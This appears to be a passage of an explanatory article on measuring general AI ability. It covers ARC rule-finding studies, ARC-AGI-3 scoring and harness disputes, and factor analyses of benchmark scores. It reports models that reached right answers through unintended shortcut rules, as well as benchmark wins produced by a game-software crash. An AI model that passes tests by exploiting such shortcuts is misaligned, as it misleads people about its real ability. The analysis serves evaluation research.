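Beger, Melanie Mitchell and colleagues tested whether models that solve a puzzle have found the rule its designer intended. They gave the 480 ConceptARC puzzles to OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, and had each model state its rule in words along with its answer. They classified each rule by hand as intended, unintended but consistent with the examples, or wrong, and compared the models' rules with rules that people had written in an earlier study.

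In one puzzle, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini's rule was to sort the shapes by size, break ties by colour code number, and remove the first two. This fitted the examples but gave the wrong answer. In another puzzle, the task was to find the colour in the middle. Claude's rule was to take the second-smallest of the numbers that appeared least often, which happened to give the right answer.

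| Solver | Correct answers | Share of these from an unintended or wrong rule |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | about 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | about 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | about 19% |
| People | 73% | about 7% |

The models received the grids as digits, had a medium reasoning budget and could run Python code. On answers alone, o3 did slightly better than people. If we count only correct answers that came from the intended rule, o3 falls to about 55% at most. The figure for people is between 54% and 68%, because the researchers could not classify about 19% of the rules behind people's correct answers. So people were probably ahead on this measure, but by an uncertain amount.

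People also saw coloured pictures, which hide the shortcut of sorting by colour code. They might have used it too if they had been given digits, but nobody has tested this. Beger and colleagues reply that researchers had used models' scores on tasks presented as those same digits to argue that models reason as people do. They also report preliminary experiments in which models seemed to depend on the standard number codes in ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2.

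When the models had to work from pictures, their scores instead understated how well they identified the rules. With Python available, o3 stated the intended rule for 40.0% of the puzzles but produced the correct grid for only 29.2%. It often identified the rule but then misread or misdrew the grid.

All three models date from 2025, and ConceptARC is easier than either ARC test, so these percentages may not hold for the systems that now score above 90%. Classifying rules by hand would also be slow for a large number of puzzles. A quicker check is to ask for more answers per puzzle, since a shortcut that works on one grid will often fail on another. The puzzles by Mondorf and colleagues have ten test inputs each. The best model they tested, Qwen3.5-27B, got at least one right in 93% of the puzzles, but all ten in only 23%. Faulty puzzles cannot explain most of this gap, because at least one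 of the eight models got all ten right in 69% of the puzzles. Some failures may be slips in copying a large grid rather than signs of a wrong rule, and it is hard to say how many slips to expect without human scores on the same puzzles.

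## Interactive game tests: ARC-AGI-3 and the effect of the software around the model

ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize launched in March 2026, replaces the static puzzles with small video games. Players get no explanation of what the buttons do or how to win, so they have to gather evidence by acting. The best models scored below 1% in March, and by November GPT-6.2 had a perfect score. But it scored only 70.3% with a different harness (the software around the model), so people disagree about how much of the result is due to the model.

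### A game without instructions

The screen is a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. The player has up to five keys and an undo button, and can sometimes click on a cell. Nothing changes between turns, so fast reactions don't help.

LS20, one of the public games, is a maze. *Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes some of the rules players must discover. The player carries a symbol, which must match a target at the goal. Some markers rotate the symbol and others change its colour. Energy is limited, and each refuelling station works only once. A new player sees only coloured blocks, and may not learn about energy until it runs out.

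Each game has at least six levels. The first is an easy introduction, and later levels combine the rules of earlier ones. The designers left out letters, numbers, pictures of real things and conventions such as green for "go". Leaving these out makes the comparison between people and machines fairer, because Dubey and colleagues had found that people lose much of their advantage in a new game when they can't recognize its objects.

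ARC Prize also wanted the games to differ. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, two games were probably too similar if one program that solved both was at most half as long as two separate solutions combined. This test is lenient. If each separate solution takes 1,000 lines and a joint program takes 1,100, the pair passes, although the games share about 900 lines of logic.

The 25 public games only demonstrate the format. Another 110 private games are harder and mostly use different rules. As with ARC-AGI-2, ARC Prize tests commercial models on a semi-private set, made up of 55 of these games, and keeps the other 55 for its annual competition.

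### Human players and the scoring formula

ARC Prize paid members of the public to try candidate games at a testing centre in San Francisco. It kept a game only if at least two of the ten people who tried it completed every level at the first attempt. As with ARC-AGI-2, the claim that people can solve 100% of the games therefore applies to the testers as a group, not necessarily to any one person.

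The score compares an agent's actions with a human baseline. For each level, *ARC-AGI-3* gives the formula

Level score = min(1.15, h / a)²

where h is the baseline number of actions and a is the agent's number. A level that the agent fails scores zero. The score for a game is a weighted average in which level 1 has a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2, and so on. It can't exceed the completed levels' share of the total weight, so an agent can't make up for unfinished levels by playing the others very fast. The final score is the average over all games.

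Here is a five-level game with a baseline of 10 actions on every level:

| Level | Agent's actions | Level score | Weight | Score × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 10 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 20 | 0.25 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 40 | 0.0625 | 4 | 0.25 |
| 5 | Failed | 0 | 5 | 0 |

The total is 4 out of a possible 15, or about 27%. Without the squaring it would be 5.5 out of 15, or 37%. ARC Prize squares the ratio because it thinks an agent needing twice as many actions as a person should get less than half the credit. This discourages blind trial and error but makes the percentages hard to interpret. An agent that finishes every level in twice the baseline number of actions scores 25%. One that plays the first two of five levels perfectly and then gets stuck scores 20%, although it has learned much less about the game.

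The human baseline is also demanding. For each level, ARC Prize uses the median number of actions among only the people who completed it, and different people can set the baseline on different levels. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from records of play that the average tester scored 48%.

The formula produces such a low average partly because fast levels can't fully make up for slow ones. A person who takes half the baseline number of actions on one level and twice the baseline on another gets at most 132% for the first and 25% for the second, which averages at most 79% if the levels have equal weight. A score of 100% is therefore well above typical human play.

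The scoring formula counts only actions in the game, so a model can think for any length of time between moves without lowering its score. The test therefore measures how much a system learns from each action, without accounting for computation or earlier training. The formula also leaves out a person's earlier experience, and how to count that is a separate dispute.

### From under 1% to 100%

ARC Prize now reports results for many models under two harnesses. The standard harness is the same for every model, while the second, a provider adapter, uses the model developer's own memory features. The dates below come from the models' entries on ARC Prize's lists.

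| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | |
| July | GPT-5.6 | 7.8% | |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | |
| September | GPT-6 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 | 70.3% | 100% |

The standard-harness scores for the last three models come from ARC Prize's December results, as Faisal reports them. ARC Prize's main results page gives one score per model and doesn't name the harness. The 97.7% for Fable 5.2 comes from that page and is presumably an adapter score, since the page lists GPT-6.2 at 100%, which is its adapter score.

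The March scores show that models made almost no progress in the games. The public games average about seven levels, and in a seven-level game the first, introductory level counts for 1/28 of the score. A model that completed only that level in every such game, at human speed, would have scored 3.6%.

High scores on the static puzzles did not carry over to the games. GPT-5.6 scored 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 but 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. Inkling 2 Small, a model Thinking Machines released in November, scored 81.7% and 2.6%. Both tests assume the same core knowledge, so if the ARC-AGI-2 scores reflected a general ability to handle new problems, we would expect higher scores on ARC-AGI-3. However, GPT-5.6's low score was partly due to its harness.

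### What the model keeps between moves

A language model has access to earlier moves only if the harness puts them in its prompt. Some program has to send the model each frame and control how much of the earlier play to include, even in ARC Prize's official set-up, which ARC Prize first described as testing without a harness.

In July, according to OpenAI, the official program deleted the model's private reasoning after every action but kept its past moves and the short replies it had written with them. When the history passed 175,000 characters, the program dropped the oldest messages. A frame has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell the history could hold only about the last 42 frames, while some levels take more than 100 actions.

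ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes the standard harness as one that carries forward the notes a model saves. If a model playing LS20 works out that touching a certain marker turned its symbol blue, it has to write this down in its reply or work it out again on the next turn. The provider adapter keeps the model's reasoning, in a form that outsiders can't read, and uses compaction, which replaces a long history with a summary.

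With the standard harness, GPT-6's score rose from 38.6% at medium reasoning effort to 62.7% at maximum. With the adapter, it scored between 98.4% and 99.9% at every setting from medium upward. Extra reasoning may have helped under the standard harness mainly because the model had to work out again what it had already understood. More effort also cut the total cost of the standard runs from about $48,000 to $26,000, because the model needed fewer actions.

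ARC Prize also found that GPT-6 used fewer actions than the median tester on 96% of levels. This must refer to play with the adapter, since the standard score is too low for the claim to be true without it. The best adapter run cost far more than the testers did, at about $340 per game. Testers were paid $115 to $140 for a session of about nine games, plus $5 for each game they solved.

### Which score measures the model?

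ARC Prize originally excluded harness results from its official leaderboard because it wanted to know how systems handle problems that nobody has prepared them for. Developers can defeat this purpose in two ways. In task-specific overfitting, they use knowledge of the particular games in the test. In domain-specific overfitting, they prepare the system for ARC-AGI-3 games in general, by training a model on large numbers of similar games or by writing playing strategies into the harness. The score then partly reflects the developers' understanding of the games.

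To see how much handmade harnesses could do, ARC Prize hired researchers to build them using three public games, then tested them on the full public set. On a variant of the game TR87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with one built by a team at Duke University. On another game, BP35, it scored 0% with or without the harness. ARC Prize concluded that such harnesses do not carry over to games their designers haven't seen.

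The example doesn't fully support that conclusion, because TR87 was not one of the three games the researchers had worked with. The Duke harness let the model write Python code to search its record of past moves, which helped greatly in one unfamiliar game but not at all in another. The same line of work later won first place in ARC Prize's research paper competition.

OpenAI objected to how the test handled memory. OpenAI's own products retain a model's reasoning and summarize its history, and neither feature gives the model a strategy for any game. When OpenAI turned both on, GPT-5.6's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text. The low official score had surprised OpenAI because GPT-5.6 had already solved open problems in mathematics and finished the video game Pokémon FireRed.

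ARC Prize compares its official test to a person walking into the testing centre with no preparation and no tools. But that person remembers what they were thinking one move earlier, so the adapter is closer to human conditions in this respect. The standard harness is better for comparing companies, because each provider's adapter may work differently. Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 by 11 points on the standard harness but trails it by about two points with adapters.

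The harness accounts for only part of GPT-6's near-perfect result, although some press coverage gave it the credit, as Constantin (2026) did in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*. The harness added 37 points. OpenAI's score on the standard harness rose by 55 points in the eight weeks between GPT-5.6 and GPT-6, and a change of harness can't explain that rise unless ARC Prize altered the standard one during that time. GPT-6 needed retained reasoning and compaction to reach 99.9%, but GPT-5.6 also had both when it scored only 38.3% on the easier public games.

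Neither harness can rule out domain-specific overfitting in training. A company could generate thousands of similar games and train its model on them, as developers can with ARC's static puzzles. ARC Prize made the private games unlike the public ones to hinder this, but it can't inspect the companies' training data. The rise from under 1% to 99.9% in less than six months could therefore reflect practice on similar games as well as a better general ability to learn.

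### Harnesses that do more than remember

NVIDIA (2026) used a more elaborate system called AVO, which it had first applied to speeding up software for its chips. AVO gives a model tools and lasting memory, and a supervisor can step in when progress stalls. With Claude Opus 5, AVO completed all 183 levels of the public games and scored 100%. NVIDIA compared this score with a "30% model baseline" and argued that results can depend on the system's design as well as the model's ability.

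That comparison mixes two sets of games. The 30% matches Opus 5's official score, and ARC Prize's official leaderboard excludes results from public games. The public games are easier (GPT-5.6 scored 13.3% on them and 7.8% on the other set), and developers can play them as often as they like while improving a system. AVO probably helped a great deal, but the 70-point difference doesn't measure how much.

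Zeng and colleagues made a better-controlled comparison by running the same models on the same public games with different harnesses. Their harness, Schema, has the model treat each game like a scientific problem:

1. The model writes a program that predicts the next frame from the current frame and an action.
2. The harness runs the program on every move so far and reports any wrong predictions, so that the model can correct it.
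3. The model uses the program to search for a sequence of actions that should reach a goal. This costs no actions in the real game.
4. The harness carries out the plan one action at a time and stops at the first surprise.

Claude Fable 5 scored 58.7% in Claude Code, Anthropic's ordinary coding harness, and 99.2% with Schema. To find out which parts mattered, Zeng and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 the ten public games with the longest human baselines and removed one part at a time:

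| Version of Schema | Score |
|---|---|
| Complete | 72.9% |
| No checking of the program against past moves | 62.3% |
| No tools for planning inside the program | 59.2% |
| Notes in prose instead of a program | 58.8% |
| No stop when a prediction fails | 52.4% |

In LS20, the version that didn't stop when a prediction was wrong assumed that refuelling stations were reusable. It took 42 more actions after its first wrong prediction, went back to a used-up station and ran out of energy.

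Schema also helped outside ARC-AGI-3. On DiG-bench, a set of text games with hidden rules, GPT-6 at medium effort won 19 of 21 public games with Schema and 11 with a basic harness. This suggests that an elaborate harness can be more than a collection of tricks for one benchmark. But Schema depends on writing a program that imitates the environment, which is practical for small turn-based games but much harder for something like a negotiation.

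Results on public games still need careful interpretation. In an earlier announcement, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues reported results that relied on a fallback rule. When one model scored below 80 on a game, they ran the game again with a stronger model and kept the better result. This requires knowing each game's score, which a developer would not normally know in a hidden test.

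The competition provides such a test. Entries run offline on hidden games, with one graphics processor and nine hours in total. In June, the leading entry, from Tufa Labs, scored 1.21%. Tufa Labs told ARC Prize that handmade tools had hurt its model's performance and that letting the model improvise worked better. The third-placed developer had their best run with all the extra components switched off, and found the public games a poor guide to the hidden ones.

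By December, scores were much higher there too. Tufa Labs won with 72.56%, and Frieder reports 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard, which also uses hidden games. Frieder's agents test guesses about a game with short bursts of actions, and keep files of confirmed rules, rejected guesses and useful scripts. The agents' weights don't change in response to the test games, so anything they learn about a game must come from these files and their prompts. But their designers built the system for this competition, so by ARC Prize's standard the score is weaker evidence of general intelligence than a similar score from an unprepared model would be.

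### Can trivial strategies win the public games?

Liew (2026) makes a more basic criticism in *Explore Before You Solve*, reporting that simple strategies can win all 25 public games. Ten supposedly need only one action, chosen without looking at the screen, and another eight need only the same action repeated 50 to 200 times. If so, a system could score highly on the public games without exploring or understanding them.

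Many of these wins are not real. Liew found that in 18 of the 25 games, clicking without coordinates crashes the game software, which then reports a win. The other results are also doubtful. Nobody can complete a game of six or more levels with one action. Liew's method for LS20 is to press one key 129 times, but the player has to transform a symbol and find a way through several mazes. Schema needed 65 planned actions for level 5 alone. Some of the reported wins might refer only to first levels, which ARC Prize deliberately made easy. Random play passes the first level of LS20 about once in 355 tries.

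To check that the later levels could not be solved by luck, ARC Prize had run programs that pressed buttons at random for up to a million steps. This check would miss some simple strategies, such as repeating one action a hundred times in a row, which random play almost never does. Still, repeating one key press is unlikely to solve levels that combine several rules.

Liew's practical conclusion is right, though much of the evidence for it is weak. ARC Prize says that scores on the public games are not a valid measure of progress toward AGI, and it has released a program that gets 100% on all of them by replaying human moves. Liew also regards the private games as the real test. Liew's entry, which used a conventional search program, scored 0.30 on hidden games. Liew reads this as 30%, but June's winning entry scored 1.21 on the same scale, which would then be 121%, so Liew's score was almost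 certainly 0.30%.

### Is the difficulty in seeing or in planning?

A person sees walls, corridors and objects at a glance, but a language model may receive each frame as 4,096 numbers. Banwait (2026), in *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition*, argues that this, more than planning, is what holds models back. Banwait gave Gemini 3.1 Pro the first level of LS20 in four ways:

| What the model received | Actions used |
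|---|---|
| The grid as numbers | 200 to 300, without finishing |
| A picture | 12 to 24 |
| A picture and a description of its layout | 12 |
| The same, with the ability to run code | 6 |

The human baseline is about 10 actions. The difference between the first two rows is large, but it comes from a single trial on one introductory level. On a harder level, Banwait found that the model failed with pictures alone but finished in six actions with a written briefing. The briefing identified the objects and explained the rules, which the game is meant to test players' ability to discover, so the result provides little evidence about perception.

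ARC Prize had already rejected the idea that perception limits the best models. Its evidence was that Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on TR87 using the Duke harness, with frames in the usual format. This isn't conclusive either, because the harness let the model examine the frames with code, which can find an object's edges without the model having to recognize them in the numbers.

ARC Prize also examined 160 runs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which both scored below 1%. It traced their failures to three recurring types of error, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*. Some of those errors may have come from the harness. After reading this analysis, OpenAI examined GPT-5.6's attempts and concluded that much of the confusion came from losing earlier reasoning.

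DiG-bench games show only short strings of letters, numbers and symbols, so models have almost no visual layout to interpret. The strongest model tested still won only 40% of the games in the two hardest tiers. Discovering hidden rules is therefore difficult for models even without a grid.

The competition results also suggest that better perception is not enough for a high score. Banwait built a program that turns each frame into a list of objects and spatial relations, and the agent that used it scored 16.53% on hidden games. Frieder's agents used the same open-weight model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, with the same processor and time limit, and scored 75.56%. Frieder also trained the model further and made it run more efficiently, so the comparison doesn't isolate one cause, but other improvements can evidently raise a score much more than Banwait's object lists did. Perception was still a serious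 obstacle for some systems, and a low score from one of them is weak evidence that it can't learn rules.

### ARC-AGI-4 and the moving target

*ARC-AGI-3* defined success in advance: a system would have to match human efficiency on private games it had not seen before. With the provider adapter, GPT-6.2 has done this on ARC Prize's measure. Faisal reports that the foundation is developing ARC-AGI-4 for early 2027, with tasks aimed at an "invention gap", the difference between applying known ideas and creating new ones.

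Each version of the test has lasted less time than the one before. ARC-AGI-1 lasted about five years, models passed 90% on ARC-AGI-2 after 16 months, and GPT-6 reached 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 in just over five months. ARC Prize says it has never treated any single version as a definition of AGI, though one could conclude from this pattern that it will always find a new reason to deny that AI has become general. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and uses each test to measure part of what is still missing. When it launched ARC-AGI-3, it said this gap was "definitionally a moving target".

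That reply is consistent, but it makes failure stronger evidence than success. If AGI means being able to learn anything a person can, a system falls short if there is even one kind of game that people learn easily and it can't. Learning every game in the set shows only that the system has closed this particular gap. Models also score low at the start of each new version partly because the designers look for tasks that people can do and current systems can't, so the score doesn't measure how far models are behind people on tasks in general.

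Tests of invention may make it harder to compare AI systems with people. The first three versions of ARC-AGI used problems that untrained people could solve in minutes, so a machine's failure was easy to interpret. But most people rarely come up with a fundamentally new idea, and AI systems have already helped to prove famous open conjectures. ARC Prize describes such proofs as exhaustive work on problems that someone has already formalized. To test whether AI systems lack an ability beyond that, ARC-AGI-4 will need tasks in which ordinary people reliably invent something and today's models do not.

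## Combining many benchmarks into one measure of general ability

GPT-5.6 did very well on ARC-AGI-2 but poorly on ARC-AGI-3, so a model's score on one test of new problems can be a poor predictor of its score on another. Combining many tests should give a more stable measure. Some researchers look for a statistical pattern in the scores of many models, as psychologists do with people's test scores. Others start from a definition of AGI, list the abilities it requires and add up a system's scores on them.

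### Factor analysis in a small example

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. The psychologist Charles Spearman reported this in 1904 and proposed that a single quantity, general intelligence or g, explains this pattern. The average correlation between tests is about 0.45 to 0.50, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

Suppose many models take benchmarks in mathematics, law and coding, and every pair of benchmarks correlates at 0.8:

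| | Mathematics | Law | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Law | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Coding | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 |

If we rescale each set of scores to have a variance of 1, the total variance is 3. Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of the scores that varies most from model to model, with the squares of the weights adding up to 1. Here the weights are equal, so each is 1/√3. The variance of the sum is the total of all nine numbers in the table divided by 3, or 7.8 / 3 = 2.6. This first component therefore carries 2.6 / 3, or about 87%, of the variance. For k benchmarks that all correlate at r, its share is

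(1 + (k − 1) × r) / k

With three unrelated benchmarks the formula still gives 33%, so a share means little until we know how many tests went into it.

Factor analysis, a similar method, treats each score as the sum of a general part and a part specific to that test, which includes errors from things like an odd question format. In the example, the general factor accounts for 80% of the variance. The first component accounts for 87% because it also includes some of the test-specific part, so the percentages from the two methods are not directly comparable.

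Neither method shows why the scores correlate. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) distinguishes g as a statistical summary from g as a real capacity that makes the scores correlate. Psychologists have disputed the second idea since at least 1916, when Godfrey Thomson showed that tests will correlate, even without a single general ability, if each draws on many small processes and shares some of them with the other tests.

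### The general factor in language models

In *Unveiling the General Intelligence Factor in Language Models*, Ilić (2023) analysed 1,232 models from a public leaderboard and found a general factor that accounted for 85% of the variance. However, leaderboards contain many near copies of the same model, which can inflate correlations. In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2024) kept only 591 of 3,862 models, those that seemed distinct enough. Across 12 tests, every correlation was positive and the average was 0.73. The general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variance, compared with 40% to 50% in people.

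Ilić and Gignac expected the tests to divide into four abilities that psychologists distinguish in people: fluid reasoning, specialized knowledge, reading and writing, and quantitative knowledge. That model failed, and the one they settled on had a general factor and a single smaller factor that combined knowledge with reading.

A low correlation between two sets of questions does not necessarily mean that they test different abilities. Scores on two sets from the same elementary mathematics test correlated at only 0.35, while scores on European history correlated at 0.94 with scores on a mixture of law, ethics and philosophy. The models averaged about 32% on both mathematics sets, where guessing would give 25%, so luck probably explains much of the difference between models on those questions.

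The selection of tests was also narrow. None covered spatial ability or short-term memory, and the three meant to measure fluid reasoning were two sets of school mathematics problems and a test of choosing plausible endings to short scenes. Ilić and Gignac therefore left open whether their factor reflects intelligence or achievement, meaning what a model has already learned. They cite the psychologist Douglas Detterman, who proposed after IBM's Watson won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* that experts write a new set of intelligence tests for the computer to take without preparation. A set of tests that mostly covers school and professional knowledge can't show whether high-scoring models also learn new tasks quickly.

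The number of factors depends on the sample too. Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) studied 29 models on 27 tasks in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* and found three factors: comprehension, reasoning and language modelling. The three were positively correlated, and 29 models is a small sample for separating them.

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, linked the pattern to training. They analysed 77 pretrained models from 21 families, a family being one developer's design in several sizes. The first component carried nearly 80% of the variance, and the first three carried about 97%. Within a family, the first component followed a simple rule:

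S = θ × log(C) + ν

S is a model's score on the component, C is the computation used to train it, and θ and ν are constants for the model family. Every tenfold increase in computation therefore adds about the same amount to S. Ruan and colleagues also used component scores to predict GPT-4's performance on agent tests, after fitting the relationship only to models weaker than GPT-3.5. A summary of ordinary benchmarks can therefore forecast performance on more complex tasks, whatever the summary represents.

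### General ability, or more training on everything?

The link with computation suggests a less interesting explanation for the general factor. Imagine three developers, each of which builds separate programs for mathematics, law and coding and sells them as one system. The programs share nothing. The scores depend only on the developer's budget:

| Budget | Mathematics | Law | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|
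| Small | 30 | 35 | 25 |
| Medium | 50 | 55 | 45 |
| Large | 70 | 75 | 65 |

Every pair of benchmarks correlates perfectly and the first component explains all of the variance, yet no system has any ability that works across subjects.

Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, tested how much of the general factor comes from model size, using 4,395 models and 19 kinds of task from the benchmark BIG-Bench Hard. The average correlation between tasks was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 after Kearns removed the effect of the number of weights. By this measure, size explains part of the correlation between tasks, but much of it remains.

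Kearns goes further and calls the dominant factor an illusory stand-in for size. In an ordinary factor analysis, one factor carried 72% of the variance that the tasks shared. Kearns's preferred model includes size and assumes that scores rise with ability along an S-shaped curve instead of a straight line. It split the dominant factor into three main ones, with 41%, 36% and 14%. But a version with the curve and without size gave almost the same split (41%, 37% and 14%), so the split came from the curve and is not evidence that the factor was really size.

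The preferred model also predicted results on tasks left out of the analysis better than Ruan and colleagues' method did, on 12 of the 19 tasks. The difference was not statistically significant, and one task, which involved working out when someone was free during the day, accounted for about 70% of the average advantage.

Release date is another possible explanation, since newer models tend to be better at everything. Krakauer collected scores for 39 models on 14 benchmarks, but only 19 models had results on all five main benchmarks. The first component of their scores explained 90% of the variance, and 77% after Krakauer removed the trend over time.

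These corrections rule out size alone and date alone as complete explanations, but they don't rule out differences in training resources. If two models have the same number of weights and were released in the same month, one may still have had far more training data and much more careful fine-tuning in every subject. The remaining correlation could come from such differences or from an ability the subjects share.

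### What happens inside one model

A factor found across models describes how the models differ from one another. It can appear even when no system has a shared ability, as with the three developers, and factor analysis can also miss a shared ability that exists. Suppose a hundred copies of one very capable model each get a little extra training in a different subject. They all rely on the same broad ability, but factor analysis would find almost no trace of that ability because it doesn't vary between copies.

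Telling the explanations apart requires an experiment. Researchers could pretrain many models of the same size on the same general text, then randomly assign each model an amount of extra training in mathematics, law and coding, with a separate random choice for each subject. If the skills are separate, extra mathematics training will raise only the mathematics score. If they rely on a common ability that mathematics training improves, the law and coding scores will rise too. Developers' wealth couldn't explain that rise, because under random assignment a model that gets more mathematics training is no more likely to get more law training.

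The transfer experiments are small versions of this design. The language model that Xi and colleagues tested improved far more in the text environment where it trained than in the others. That suggests that gains in different environments are mostly separate, but the model had already been pretrained, and any common ability may have formed then. Testing this would require varying the extra material during pretraining.

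Kearns suggests intervening in the network. One could find the parts that matter most for mathematics, switch them off and see whether law and coding scores also fall. The results should be compared with those from switching off other parts that matter equally for basic language, since a model that can no longer read the questions will fail every test.

### Do stronger systems become more general?

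Hernández-Orallo (2019) asked in *AI Generality and Spearman's Law of Diminishing Returns* whether AI systems could keep getting more powerful without getting more general. A system can raise its average score by adding techniques that each work on one group of tasks, without improving on the rest.

Spearman found that the average correlation between people's scores on different tests was 0.78 in a low-ability group but 0.47 in a group of normal ability. This may mean that specialized skills matter more at higher levels of ability. Hernández-Orallo looked for the same drop in the results of a 2015 video game competition and among simple programs acting in small artificial worlds. Correlations did not fall among the more able agents in either case, but there was no clear evidence that they rose.

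Krakauer reports a rise and then a fall for language models, using four benchmarks:

| Release period | Models | Share of the first component |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| September 2024 onward | 4 | 64% |

According to Krakauer, developers all began with the same approach of using larger networks and more data, then started to specialize in areas such as long reasoning and tool use. There are too few models to support much of this explanation. Scores from three models can have at most two components, so the first must account for at least half of the variance even if the scores are random. With four models, it must account for at least a third. Krakauer's significance tests did not confirm a second factor in any period with enough models to test.

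The fall from 92% to 80% could also happen without any specialization. Suppose that on each of three benchmarks, differences in general ability contribute a variance of 4 and test-specific differences contribute 1. The correlation between benchmarks is 4 / 5 = 0.8, as in the first example, and the first component accounts for 87% of the variance. If the next generation of models differs less in general ability, so that it contributes a variance of only 1, the correlation drops to 1 / 2 = 0.5 and the first component's share to 67%. Scores that crowd together near the top of a benchmark have the same effect, and average scores did rise between the two periods.

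Psychologists raised this objection to Spearman's result because scores often vary less in able groups. When Fogarty and Stankov gave the more able group harder problems, the drop disappeared and even reversed. A fair test for AI would likewise give new models benchmarks that are as hard for them as the old benchmarks were for earlier models.

Krakauer also subtracts the first component from the five main benchmarks. Seven of the ten correlations between the remainders are negative, with an average of −0.24 across all ten, and Krakauer concludes that models gain some skills at the expense of others. But the first component is nearly a plain average of the five scores, so each model's remainders must add up to about zero, and a positive remainder on one benchmark must be offset by negative ones elsewhere. With five equally variable benchmarks, subtracting the average is enough to produce an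 average correlation of −1 / (5 − 1), or −0.25. The pairs that stayed positive are more informative, including competition mathematics with graduate-level science (0.59) and school mathematics with coding (0.53).

None of these correlations measures how general a single system is. Hernández-Orallo considered measuring this by the spread of the system's scores, but if every task is either passed or failed, the spread depends entirely on the pass rate. The later measure based on task difficulty avoids this problem by separating capability from generality.

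### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Most benchmarks stop being useful within a few years because the best models approach a perfect score. The research group Epoch AI built the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) to compare models over longer periods. It combines 41 benchmarks on one scale. Researchers can use it to compare two models that never took the same test, as long as results from other models link their tests.

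The method comes from item response theory, which testing companies use to compare students who sat different exams. As Epoch AI explains, it estimates a capability C for each model and a difficulty D for each benchmark. A third number, α, sets how sharply scores on a benchmark rise with capability:

expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α × (C − D)))

On a benchmark with a difficulty of 140 and an α of 0.2, a model with a capability of 130 should score about 12%, one at 140 should score 50%, and one at 150 about 88%. Epoch AI estimates the capability, difficulty and α values together. According to its *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, models count as more capable if they do well on hard benchmarks, and benchmarks count as hard if capable models do badly on them.

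One index value can correspond to very different scores on different benchmarks. In Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*, GPT-5 mini at medium effort has an index of about 142. The model scored 78% on a practice version of a mathematics competition and 19% on FrontierMath, a set of much harder problems. Epoch AI publishes a curve for each benchmark that converts an index value into an expected score.

The distance between two scores depends partly on how the scale is defined. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at medium effort at 150, which fixes every other value. Doubling all the capabilities and difficulties and halving every α would leave the predictions unchanged. A differently shaped curve could also stretch one part of the scale and compress another. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* makes this objection by comparison with IQ, where the step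 from 85 to 100 need not be the same increase in ability as the step from 115 to 130. It also points out that benchmarks depend on the models of their time, so an apparent acceleration in 2024 might come from the tests rather than the models.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, proposes using it to detect sudden accelerations in AI progress. That works only if a ten-point rise represents about the same amount of progress in different years. Ranking models is safer, because stretching the scale doesn't change their order.

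A single scale also assumes that benchmarks have the same order of difficulty for everyone. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* includes people in the comparison and finds that this assumption fails, because some tests are trivial for people and hard for models. It instead gives each test-taker four ability scores. Even among models, Epoch AI found a second pattern in the scores, which it called "Claudiness". Epoch AI's index is therefore most useful for comparing AI models on the kinds of task that developers already test.

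### Scores built from a definition

A definition of AGI can include abilities that existing benchmarks neglect. *Levels of AGI* (Morris et al., 2023), from Google DeepMind, separates performance, or how well a system does, from generality, or how many kinds of task it can do. Its levels, from lowest to highest, are emerging, competent, expert, virtuoso and superhuman. Competent means at least as good as the median skilled adult, and expert means at least the 90th percentile. The paper classified the language models of the time as "Emerging AGI".

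Morris and colleagues describe what a suitable set of tests should look like but don't supply one. A system's rating can also depend heavily on the share of tasks it must do well to reach a level. Suppose a system is expert at 60 tasks out of 100, competent at another 25 and below competent at the other 15. If reaching a level requires performing at that level on more than half of the tasks, the system is an expert AGI. If it requires 80%, the system is competent, and if it requires 90%, the system is only emerging. Google DeepMind's later cognitive framework, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, assesses abilities such as learning, memory and reasoning separately, which makes weak areas easier to see.

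Hendrycks and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, do produce a total. They define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They took ten abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a widely used map of human mental abilities, and gave each a weight of 10%:

| Ability (maximum 10 points) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
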